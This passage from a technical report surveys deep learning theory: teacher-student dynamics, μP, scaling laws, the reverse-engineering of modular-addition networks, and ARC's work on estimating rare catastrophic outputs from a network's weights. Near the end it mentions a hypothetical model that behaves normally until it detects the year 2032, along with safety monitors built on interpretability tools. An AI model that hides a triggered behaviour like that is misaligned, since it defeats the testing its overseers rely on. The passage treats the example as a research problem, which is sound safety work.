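| Hidden features | Stay close to their random start | Adapt to the data |
| Description of training | Linear equation with a fixed kernel | Equation for a moving density of neurons |

Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on data with 100 inputs, where the correct answers came from a network with three ReLU neurons. As they added neurons, the network with the 1/√n scaling generalised poorly, whereas the test error with the 1/n scaling stayed close to zero. Simon and colleagues compare the 1/√n scaling to a material that springs back after a light push, and the 1/n scaling to a material whose internal structure changes under a harder push.

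The equation for the density is nonlinear, and theorists usually have to solve it numerically. This limit therefore lacks the explicit formula of the lazy limit, but it describes learning more realistically.

### Following thousands of weights with a few numbers

Some nonlinear models can be simplified even when they have few hidden neurons. In a teacher-student model, a network with fixed weights (the teacher) supplies the right answers for random inputs, and another network (the student) learns to imitate it. In 1995, Biehl and Schwarze, and also Saad and Solla, derived equations for a few summary numbers that describe how such a student learns. *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques* (Straat and Biehl, 2019) extended the method to ReLU.

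In their simplest case, the student and the teacher have one ReLU neuron each and N inputs, which are independent draws from the standard bell curve. Let J be the student's list of weights and B the teacher's, with B of length 1. Only two summary numbers matter:

- R = J·B, the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's
- Q = J·J, the squared length of the student's weights

The angle φ between the two lists follows from cos φ = R/√Q. Each example appears only once, the learning rate is η/N, and time α is the number of examples so far divided by N. When N is very large, the summary numbers follow

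dR/dα = η(H − R/2)

dQ/dα = η(2G − Q) + η²(H − 2G + Q/2)

where

H = (π − φ + sin φ·cos φ)/(2π)

G = √Q·(sin φ + (π − φ)·cos φ)/(2π)

The equations need no other information because the inputs are random. The student's and teacher's weighted sums follow a joint bell curve, and R and Q fix its shape. The average effect of one example on R and Q therefore depends only on R and Q. Individual examples differ, but each changes the student so little that the differences cancel out.

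The student's average error on new inputs also depends only on these numbers, and equals (1 + Q)/4 − G. If the student starts with R = 0 and Q = 0.25, its initial error is 0.233. The error reaches zero at R = Q = 1, where the student's weights equal the teacher's.

Close to that point, the differences shrink at rates of η/2 and η − η²/2. The second rate is positive only if η is below 2, so the equations give the learning rate at which training stops working. With η = 0.1, the difference that shrinks more slowly halves every 14 units of time, or about every 14,000 examples when N is 1,000. Straat and Biehl simulated students with 1,000 inputs at several learning rates, and the results agreed well with the equations.

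They then gave the student and the teacher two neurons each and 10,000 inputs. Seven summary numbers now replace the student's 20,000 weights. In both the equations and the simulation, the student got stuck for a while at a point where each of its neurons had an overlap of about 0.52 with each of the teacher's. Then each student neuron specialised in one teacher neuron and the error fell. For this case, Straat and Biehl left out the terms with η², so their equations hold only for small learning rates.

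The method also shows how the activation function affects the student's use of extra neurons. Suppose the student has three neurons and the teacher has only two. With ReLU, two student neurons can together reproduce one teacher neuron, because ½ReLU(z) + ½ReLU(z) = ReLU(z). With a sigmoid, they can't combine in this way, and the weights of the spare neuron shrink to zero.

*Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for a fixed number of hidden neurons, the error of the equations describing training is at most a constant divided by √N over any fixed stretch of time, where N is the number of inputs. The proof requires a smooth, bounded activation function, so it covers sigmoids but not ReLU. A single training run with 784 inputs and a teacher network with four neurons closely followed the equations.

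They write that finding the end point of these coupled nonlinear equations by mathematics alone "would seem to be impossible". They found it for sigmoid networks anyway, by solving the equations numerically, seeing what form the end point takes, and then expanding around it. If the teacher's answers contain noise of size σ, only the first layer learns, and the learning rate is small, the final error is about

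(σ²η/2π)·(L + M/√3)

where M is the number of teacher neurons and L is the number of spare student neurons. Each spare neuron therefore adds about 1.7 times as much error as a useful one. When both layers learn, the error no longer grows with the size of the student.

These results depend on inputs that are pure noise and on a new example at every training step. Photographs have structure, and people usually train networks on the same ones many times. The equations also normally have to be solved numerically, so they are consistent with the evidence that closed forms for training are rare. But they show that thousands of weights in a nonlinear network can have a short, accurate description.

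### Single-index models and quadratic activations

In a single-index model, the target output depends on one direction in the data. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a blog post by a researcher in the field, describes the model as a projection onto that direction followed by a nonlinear function. The student, which is the network being trained, has to learn the direction. We can track its progress with m, the cosine of the angle between its weights and that direction.

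With N random inputs, m starts at about 1/√N. Suppose the student has the same nonlinear function g as the target, its weights have a fixed length, and it follows gradient flow on the average loss. If g(z) = z² − 1, m grows at a rate proportional to m(1 − m²). If g(z) = z³ − 3z, the rate is proportional to m²(1 − m²), which is far slower when m is small. Going from 10,000 inputs to a million makes the search for the direction take about 1.6 times as long with the first function and about ten times as long with the second. We can therefore calculate in advance how much the nonlinearity's shape affects the task's difficulty.

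Networks whose activation function is z² can be even simpler. Take one input, any number of hidden neurons, output weights fixed at 1 and no added constants. The output is Σ(wᵢx)² = Sx², where S is the sum of the squared weights. Under gradient flow on half the sum of the squared errors,

S′ = 4S(A − CS)

where A is the sum of x²y over the training examples and C is the sum of x⁴. This is the logistic equation once more, so S has an explicit formula. All the weights grow or shrink by the same factor, so each one is wᵢ(t) = wᵢ(0)·√(S(t)/S(0)). This gives a closed form for every weight, at every time and from every starting point, in a network that is nonlinear in both its input and its weights.

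Park's theorem does not exclude this, because it applies only to activation functions that are nonzero where their slope is zero. Still, the example shows that training can have a formula even with a nonlinear activation function. With d inputs, S becomes a table with d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, however many hidden neurons there are. Simon and colleagues report that recent work has described the training of such networks in detail for random data.

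### Predicting errors on new data

The kernel can also predict how well a lazy network will do on new data. It splits any target function into independent patterns, each with a strength λ. These strengths make up the kernel's spectrum, which depends on the architecture and on how the inputs are distributed.

Several groups have derived formulas for the average test error from the spectrum. In a version that Jamie Simon and others published in 2023, a network trained to the end on n noiseless examples learns a fraction L = λ/(λ + κ) of each pattern. The number κ takes whatever value makes these fractions add up to n, so n examples provide a fixed budget of learning that the patterns share. The expected test error is

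n/(n − ΣL²) · Σ(1 − L)²a²

where a is the size of each pattern in the target.

Suppose a kernel has ten patterns of strength 1 and a thousand of strength 0.001, and we have 20 examples. Then κ is about 0.091, and the network learns 92% of each strong pattern but only 1% of each weak one. For a target of size 1, the predicted error is 0.012 if the target is one of the strong patterns and 1.70 if it is one of the weak ones. Always answering zero would give an error of 1, so the network does worse than that on a weak pattern.

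Simon and colleagues report that predictions of this kind closely match experiments with linearised networks. For networks that learn features, the kernel often overestimates how many examples they need.

### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The feature-learning limit has led to a practical method called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. The best learning rate normally changes with a network's width, and searching for it on a very large model takes a lot of compute. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale the initial weights, the output and the learning rates so that every layer keeps learning features at a steady pace as the width grows.

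Adam's learning rate in the hidden layers should be inversely proportional to the network's width. Like sign descent, Adam moves each weight by about one learning rate per step. A hidden neuron in a network of width n has n incoming weights, and their changes mostly push its weighted sum in the same direction, so the sum changes by about n times the learning rate. Making the learning rate proportional to 1/n keeps this change the same size as the network gets wider. If 0.001 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.0000625 at a width of 4,096.

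In 2022, Yang and colleagues tuned the settings of a language model with 40 million weights and transferred them to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results for the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with the same number of weights. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model. In smaller tests with transformers, the best learning rate fell with increasing width under the standard scaling but stayed almost the same under μP.

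Simon and colleagues point out that the theory does not fully explain why the best settings transfer between networks of different widths. It describes networks whose width goes to infinity, while the width of a real network is much smaller than the size of its dataset. Transfer works in practice because the best settings stop changing at moderate widths, and researchers have only begun to explain why this happens.

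### The case for a theory of deep learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon and colleagues, April 2026) brings this work together to argue for the claim in its title. It gives five lines of evidence, including solvable models, simplifying limits, and the fact that theorists can increasingly work out the effects of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the width) one at a time, as μP does for width.

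They also cite simple empirical laws, such as the edge of stability. The best known are scaling laws, in which a model's loss on new data falls as a power of its size, the amount of data or the amount of computation. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the loss of language models was proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.076, so doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by about 5%. Engineers use such laws to plan large training runs, but they get the exponents by fitting curves to smaller runs, much as the Babylonians predicted eclipses from a cycle they had found in past records.

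Different networks often end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Models of text and models of images also seem to represent the world more similarly as they improve, though this finding depends on how researchers measure similarity. If the details of a network matter so little, a simple explanation may cover many networks.

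Simon and colleagues reply to sceptics' complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by saying that deep learning's practical success is recent and has given theorists many new phenomena to explain. They agree that a theory of large language models is a long way off, but think that theories of individual parts can be useful before then. They compare their own approach to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology, and expect all three to be necessary. They tell those who call for a theory of data instead that we need both. They doubt that AI will suddenly solve the problem without human help, and argue that people need a theory they can read to oversee AI systems.

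They acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws a priori in realistic settings. As *Thoughts on learning mechanics* explains, an exponent combines the effects of the data, the architecture and the training method, so a correct prediction would be good evidence that a theory has the right concepts. They also lack a unified solvable model for fully nonlinear networks. They expect their theory to fail in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", which they accept in exchange for a simple account of large networks.

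### Why a small network can be harder

This last point matters for the five-step argument, whose conclusion about "even very small networks" suggests that if small networks have no a priori explanation, large ones cannot have one either. For questions about averages, large networks may have an a priori explanation even where small ones do not.

One formula describes the wide ReLU network from earlier in this section, but we have to describe a small one case by case. For a single input x = 1, the kernel averages 1 over random seeds, with a typical deviation of 1.73/√n for n hidden neurons. With 10,000 neurons, the deviation is under 2%, so nearly every seed gives almost the same kernel. With two, there is a one in four chance that both start out inactive, in which case the kernel is zero and the network cannot learn the example. Other seeds give very different learning speeds, and the kernel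 changes during training.

Similarly, in the earlier comparison with a gas, a roomful of air has a steady pressure but three molecules in a box do not. Park's conjecture that larger networks are no easier to solve exactly concerns the path of each weight, so it is compatible with everything in this section.

Small networks are difficult mainly for these statistical methods. We can still write out the function of the seven-number network in full, or search all its cases for the best weights. A method that works for infinitely wide networks may still fail for large real ones. Many theorists believe that real networks approximate infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it. It would be false if being finite gave networks some general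 advantage that they could not get in any other way.

### Critics of the programme

In *Quick paper review*, a reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, finds the case for some kind of theory more convincing than the case for its usefulness. The reviewer argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained things people already knew. μP is the main exception, but the reviewer thinks engineers could have found even that rule by experiment or from a toy model.

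The short derivation of the 1/n rule above supports the point about toy models. But a toy model is also theory, and a rule derived from it is a priori even if experiments could have revealed the same rule. Explaining facts that were already known is a more serious weakness, because theorists who know the answer can choose assumptions that lead to it. This objection applies less to predictions such as the student's critical learning rate, because they contain no adjustable numbers.

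One reader commenting on *Quick paper review* suggests that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about the best language models, the missing piece may be a theory of data. The reviewer replies that something about networks and their training must matter too, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* is sympathetic to the programme, but its author has not yet found a satisfying theory of data and considers single-index models the closest attempt.

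The same reviewer was harsher in the comments on another post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, calling the programme so unambitious "as to be uninteresting". A commenter compared today's theorists to physicists before the Second World War, whose tools explained only small parts of the sun but eventually led to a full theory of it. The reviewer answered that those physicists already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from, while deep learning theorists have no equivalent knowledge of how training produces capable systems. The reviewer became slightly more positive after reading more of the work on the feature-learning limit.

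Learning mechanics does not try to uncover the algorithm that any particular network has learned, and for a priori explanation this is the most important objection to it. Simon and colleagues largely accept the objection and leave the task to mechanistic interpretability. A theory of averages might predict how quickly a network will learn to add numbers, and how many examples it will need, without explaining how it adds them.

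## A small network explained: modular addition

Researchers know in detail how some small networks do modular addition, in which the count returns to zero on reaching a fixed number p, as the hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. The best-known of these networks use ReLU and were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so they have both the nonlinear activation and the adaptive optimiser that premises 2 and 3 treat as obstacles. They are also much larger than the seven-number network.

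### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each input number is represented as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a single 1. The network computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. It has about 227,000 weights, including those in a hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons.

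The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but kept failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The trained network turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the angle as a cosine and a sine. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and because a full turn leads back to the start, the modulus takes care of itself. The cosine and sine of the combined angle follow from two school identities:

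cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The score for each possible answer c comes from a third:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.

We can follow the steps for 5 + 4 modulo 7. With k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The combined angle therefore has

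cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of two sevenths of a turn, so the answer is 2. Its score is 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90. Frequencies 2 and 3 give the same set of scores but assign them to different wrong answers. If we add up the scores from all three frequencies, the right answer gets 3 and every wrong answer gets −0.5.

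Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is 113, because a single one barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and an answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

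### Evidence from the weights and from deletions

Any list of 113 numbers can be split into a constant plus waves of 56 different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues split the network's input weights this way, only six frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later parts of the network used only five of them. The sines and cosines of those five frequencies also reproduced the weights between the hidden neurons and the scores, with an error of less than 0.55%. A formula with five adjustable numbers accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.44 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c.

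The network could still not be using the pattern found in its weights, so the researchers tested this by deleting parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had mostly been noise. The hidden layer represents the five frequencies along ten directions, one for each sine and cosine. Removing these directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer the same score.

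The researchers read the frequencies off the weights, but they had to run the network on all the input pairs to see what the hidden layer did with those frequencies. In this report's terms, their explanation is partly a priori from the weights and partly a posteriori.

### A different algorithm for the same sums

A transformer's attention mechanism controls how the network mixes information from different positions in the input. In Nanda's network, it does some of the multiplication in the identities. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied similar transformers, including some in which attention only averages the two inputs. Depending on the architecture, they found either Nanda's algorithm, which they named the "clock", or another, which they named the "pizza".

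The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The direction of this midpoint from the centre is w(a + b)/2, half the angle we need, or exactly opposite to it. The hidden layer then doubles the angle. This also settles the uncertainty about direction, since half a turn becomes a full turn when doubled. The score for each answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

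The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Modulo 7 at frequency 1, it is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 1, because 5 and 1 are nearly on opposite sides of the circle. The right answer still scores highest for 5 + 1, but by a smaller margin.

As with the two expressions for the seven-number network, correct outputs alone do not reveal which algorithm a network uses.

### ReLU as numerical integration

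Nanda and Zhong had shown what the hidden layer outputs, but not how its ReLUs produce it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked this out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* for transformers that average the two inputs and add modulo 59.

Almost every hidden neuron in their main model has one dominant frequency and a phase φ, a shift along the wave. Leaving aside the distance factor, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)), where s = w(a + b)/2 is the halved angle. It then adds this value to the score for c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), where the phase is twice that on the input side.

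The neurons' phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral over all phases. This integral has an exact value:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ))·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c))

Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve. Five neurons with evenly spaced phases are enough to come within 11% of the exact value.

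Without the ReLU nonlinearity, this part of the network would contribute nothing to the answer. ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of |z|. Over a full circle, the contribution from z cancels out, so the whole result comes from |z|.

The integral also shortens the explanation. Checking the hidden layer on all 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million multiplications, because each pair involves about 65,500 weights. Yip and colleagues instead calculated a limit on the error directly from the weights. The curve being integrated never has a slope steeper than 2, so each rectangle's width and position limit its error. Adding these limits together gives a limit on the total error for every a, b and c at once, in a number of steps proportional to the number of weights.

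For the four frequencies of their main model, this limit was between 48% and 70% of the layer's typical output. The actual error, which they measured by running all the pairs, was between 3% and 5%. The limit is loose, but they derived it from the weights without running any sums, so it is an a priori result about a trained ReLU layer, given its weights.

The explanation was incomplete at first. The clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the model's scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. The clock formula's better fit came from a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice their main frequency. This wave strengthens the right answer where the pizza signal is weakest, when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle.

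Yip and colleagues trained 150 more models with other random seeds. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. Among these 100, the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The account therefore describes most of the models well, but not all.

### Writing the weights by hand

We can also write down weights that do modular addition without training anything. Suppose a neuron has input weights cos(wa + φ₁) for the first number and cos(wb + φ₂) for the second, an output weight cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂), and the activation function z². Squaring the sum of the two inputs produces the product

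2·cos(wa + φ₁)·cos(wb + φ₂) = cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

Multiplying by the output weight gives ½cos(w(a + b − c)), plus other terms that depend on the phases. If there are many neurons with random phases, the other terms cancel and the right answer gets the highest score.

Andrey Gromov published a formula of this kind for quadratic activations in 2023. Yip and colleagues object that he showed only that trained weights look roughly like single waves, which doesn't establish that trained networks use the formula.

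*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if ReLU replaces the square and the weights stay the same, the chance of a right answer approaches one as the number of neurons grows. Each neuron's average contribution is weaker, about 0.135 times cos(w(a + b − c)) instead of 0.5 times, but adding neurons makes up for that.

These are complete a priori accounts of networks with nonlinear activation functions. But someone designed these networks, and premise 2 also concerns the networks that training produces.

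### Why training finds waves

One way to predict the result of training is to assume that it maximises the margin, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, relative to the size of the weights. In 2023, Depen Morwani and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network, the weights with the largest margin are single-frequency waves. Memana (2026) notes in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that the theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons for a modulus p, or 448 when p is 113.

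Morwani and colleagues' result depends on how they measure the size of the weights, and their measure is unusual. Gradient descent and Adam can favour different margins, as the example with separable data showed, and theorists have not agreed on which margin Adam favours in networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis that found the ordinary straight-line margin. It also cites later work that argued Adam's small constant ε hardly matters in practice and then found a different margin. So the proof makes it less surprising that networks learn waves, but it does not show that AdamW must find them.

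Daniel Kunin and colleagues (2025) described the path of training instead of its end point. They consider networks that start from very small weights. Dormant neurons first turn towards the most useful direction, then active neurons reduce the loss as far as they can, and the process repeats. For modular addition with quadratic activations, the network therefore learns frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest in the encoding of the inputs. But networks like Nanda's encode each input with a single 1, which contains every frequency equally strongly, so this rule doesn't determine the order in which they learn the frequencies.

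The random starting weights can break the tie. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23, using AdamW on all possible pairs. Every neuron ended up with a single frequency and an output phase equal to twice its input phase. Together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

They then replaced ReLU after training, without changing any weights. The network still got every sum right with the absolute value, the square or a rescaled softplus, ln(1 + e²ˣ). With x or x³ it scored about 4%, no better than guessing. Only the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike seems to matter, which agrees with Yip's finding that the computation relies entirely on |z|.

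This result led He and colleagues to use the square as a stand-in for ReLU in their theory. Let α be the size of a neuron's input wave at one frequency, β the size of its output wave, and D the gap between twice the input phase and the output phase. Under gradient flow, while the weights are small,

α′ ≈ 2pαβ·cos D

β′ ≈ pα²·cos D

Other neurons and other frequencies do not appear in these equations, so we can follow each frequency separately. The quantity α²β·sin D stays constant, so D shrinks as the waves grow. This explains why the output phases in trained networks are double the input phases.

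The equations also explain why each neuron ends up with a single frequency. If two frequencies start at the same size, one with D at 10 degrees and the other at 60, the first grows about twice as fast. Larger waves also grow faster, so its lead keeps increasing. He and colleagues prove that when all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest gap becomes dominant with high probability. In this idealised setting, someone who knows the seed can work out from the starting phases which frequency each neuron will end up with, before training begins.

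A second paper from the same team, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proves a more general result, for any finite group. A finite group is a finite set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of shuffling a pack of cards. When a network with quadratic activations is trained on the whole table, each neuron converges with probability one to a single irreducible representation, which generalises the idea of a frequency to any group. In modular addition, every frequency is equally likely.

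### How far this extends to ReLU

The results for ReLU are weaker. He and colleagues show that the gradient on a single-frequency neuron mostly strengthens that frequency. It also pushes the neuron towards some multiples of the frequency, but this push falls roughly as one over the square of the multiple. Small traces of these multiples appeared in their experiments. They also found that networks with quadratic activations, which are easier to analyse, often trained unstably, while ReLU reliably produced the waves.

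Memana proves that a single ReLU neuron need not settle on one frequency. The counterexample starts with a neuron that is active for only one pair of numbers and whose output weights favour the wrong answers. Training reduces the neuron's value until it switches off. Its weights then stop changing for good, and they contain all the frequencies in equal strength. With a modulus of 113, each of the 56 frequencies would make up less than 2% of the total.

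An appendix drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol gives another case, in which the neuron stays active but memorises a single sum. It also extends the counterexample to gradient descent with a fixed step size. Neither result covers Adam or softplus.

Memana's theorem shows that such starting points have a positive probability, but it can be extremely small. With a modulus of 113, a random start would almost never leave a neuron active for exactly one of the 12,769 pairs. So the counterexample rules out a guarantee for every ReLU neuron but casts little doubt on the usual tendency. Work on ReLU continues. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), for instance, develops a theory of grokking for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

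### What the seed decides

Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer five times with different seeds. All five runs learned the same algorithm, but with different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

There are more than 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from 56, and all of them look equally good before training because of a symmetry in modular addition. If we rename every number by multiplying it by some nonzero r, modulo 113, the addition table stays the same, since ra + rb = r(a + b). But a wave of frequency k becomes one of frequency rk. Because 113 is prime, a suitable r can turn any frequency into any other.

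Renaming also doesn't change the probability of any starting network, provided that the initial weights for each number are drawn from the same distribution and the training pairs are chosen at random. Adam applies the same formula to every weight, regardless of which number the weight belongs to. Before the seed is drawn, every frequency must therefore have the same chance of ending up in the trained network.

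This proof takes a few lines, needs no equation for the path of training, and applies to Nanda's transformer as it was trained, with ReLU and AdamW. It is consistent with Yip's 151 models, whose frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all the possible values. But symmetry does not explain why the network learns waves at all, or how many it learns.

The number of frequencies a network uses is harder to predict. If each of 512 neurons chose independently among 56 frequencies, as in the theory for quadratic activations, the chance that every frequency appeared would be above 99%. Nanda's transformers used between three and five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes the same contrast in earlier work, where networks with one hidden layer used all the frequencies and one-layer transformers used far fewer. A theory that treats neurons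 as independent evidently omits something important about transformers.

The learning rule can make a difference too. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with Adam to add modulo 31 needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to keep 95% of their accuracy, while networks trained with another rule, DFC, needed 9.3. The two rules differ in more than their use of Adam, so the comparison does not isolate Adam's effect.

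The timing of grokking also depends on the seed. All five of Nanda's runs had memorised their training pairs by about step 1,400, but they learned to handle new pairs at different times. Nanda and colleagues could detect the change early by measuring how well the five frequencies worked on their own, because this measure improved long before the network's accuracy on new pairs did. However, they had to get the frequencies from the finished network, and they acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the change will happen.

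Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks mathematicians to work on a broader question: which algorithm does training select when many would fit the data? For modular addition, theory can now largely predict the kind of feature and the odds of each frequency. The particular frequencies can be calculated from the seed only in simplified networks.

### Measuring an explanation by its proof

People can disagree about whether an explanation of a network is any good. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) proposed judging an explanation by how short a proof of the network's accuracy it allows. They studied small transformers, with attention but no ReLU layer, that pick out the largest of several numbers. They aimed to prove that a trained model answers correctly on at least a certain share of all inputs.

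The most obvious way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the proof is very long. A model that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63, for example, has almost 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, so it must use some fact about how the model works, such as that attention goes mainly to the largest number. Because such facts are only approximately true, the proof must allow for the worst case, and it therefore guarantees less accuracy than the model really has.

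Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs generally required more knowledge of the mechanism, and more accurate knowledge gave better guarantees. Researchers can therefore use the length of a proof to measure how short an explanation is.

Yip's work applies the test to a ReLU layer, and the result shows what a short proof costs. Running every pair establishes that the error is at most 5%, while the much shorter calculation guarantees only that it is at most 70%. Much of the difference comes from errors that cancel. Where the neurons' phases are too crowded, the sum is too large, and where they are too sparse, it is too small. Yip and colleagues could not find a quick way to take this into account. (Their limit also concerns only the output of the hidden layer, and does not by itself prove that the model adds correctly.)

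Yip and colleagues say that describing a layer by running it on every input provides no understanding of how it works internally, even if the outputs follow a neat formula. Many readers of Nanda's paper would probably say they had learned something about the hidden layer from the formula. These are different standards of explanation. The proof-based one is stricter and has the advantage that a plausible story is not enough to meet it.

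In larger networks, the allowances for error accumulate with each approximate step, so a short proof may guarantee nothing useful. This is one reason some researchers look for estimates instead of proofs.

### From one sum to a language model

Nanda's network does one simple task, and the mathematics needed to describe its solution already existed. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a lot of manual work. They point out that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks, and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this problem.

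Levine wrote in September 2026 that people, including the engineers who build AI systems, can often understand how a system reasons only by reading the text it produces along the way. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of Anthropic's interpretability team, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Both statements are about the scale of these systems. Nanda's transformer has been explained even though it has a nonlinear activation function and was trained using an optimiser with memory, so those two features alone cannot make a network inexplicable.

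Some of the people who know this work best have since changed their aims. Neel Nanda, who did most of the reverse-engineering of the modular-addition transformer, describes in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team began testing its methods on tasks related to the safety of current models. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a large model's mechanisms had proven difficult. His team is now concentrating on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

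## Predicting outputs from the weights without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, wants to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without assuming that a sample of test runs is typical. Such an estimate is a priori in this report's terms, and it only has to be close, unlike a proof, which must allow for the worst case.

If we attach a detector that outputs 1 when the network does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise, the detector's average output is the probability of a catastrophe. The usual way to estimate this average is to run the network on many random inputs, but rare events may never appear among them. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

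The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how knowledge of a network's structure could help estimate the probability of a rare output. Suppose a catastrophe detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and analysing the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. We could measure each condition's probability with a few million runs, but we would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see all three hold at once.

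### Deduction and sampling

ARC illustrates its approach with a network whose input is a string of n zeros and ones. A rough first argument suggests that the average output is 0. Someone then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is about 1, because random inputs are usually typical. ARC's estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 if n is 20, because it counts 1 for each tested input and 0 for all the others.

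This answer seems counterintuitive, and it is badly wrong if the network always outputs 1. But ARC believes that any such network has a short explanation for its constant output, and that the estimator should answer 1 only when it has that explanation. The estimator may run the network, but each run is evidence only about the input tested. ARC calls this deductive reasoning, and calls sampling inductive reasoning.

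ARC calls estimates of this kind "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of the term. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the requirement as a ban on assuming that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. The ban also applies to parts of the network. For instance, if two neurons are correlated on a hundred sample inputs, the estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general.

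### The matching sampling principle

If we run a network on N random inputs and average the results, the squared error is typically the variance of the output divided by N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so a smaller ε means more runs and a more accurate answer. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that deduction can always do at least as well. For every architecture there is an estimator, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation, such that for every ε:

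- the length of the explanation is at most proportional to the number of weights
- the estimator takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor
- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output
- the estimator is mechanistic

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the average. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, called the context, and asks for the average output for each context. The estimator has to be accurate for contexts chosen at random, and a short explanation cannot list the averages for all of them.

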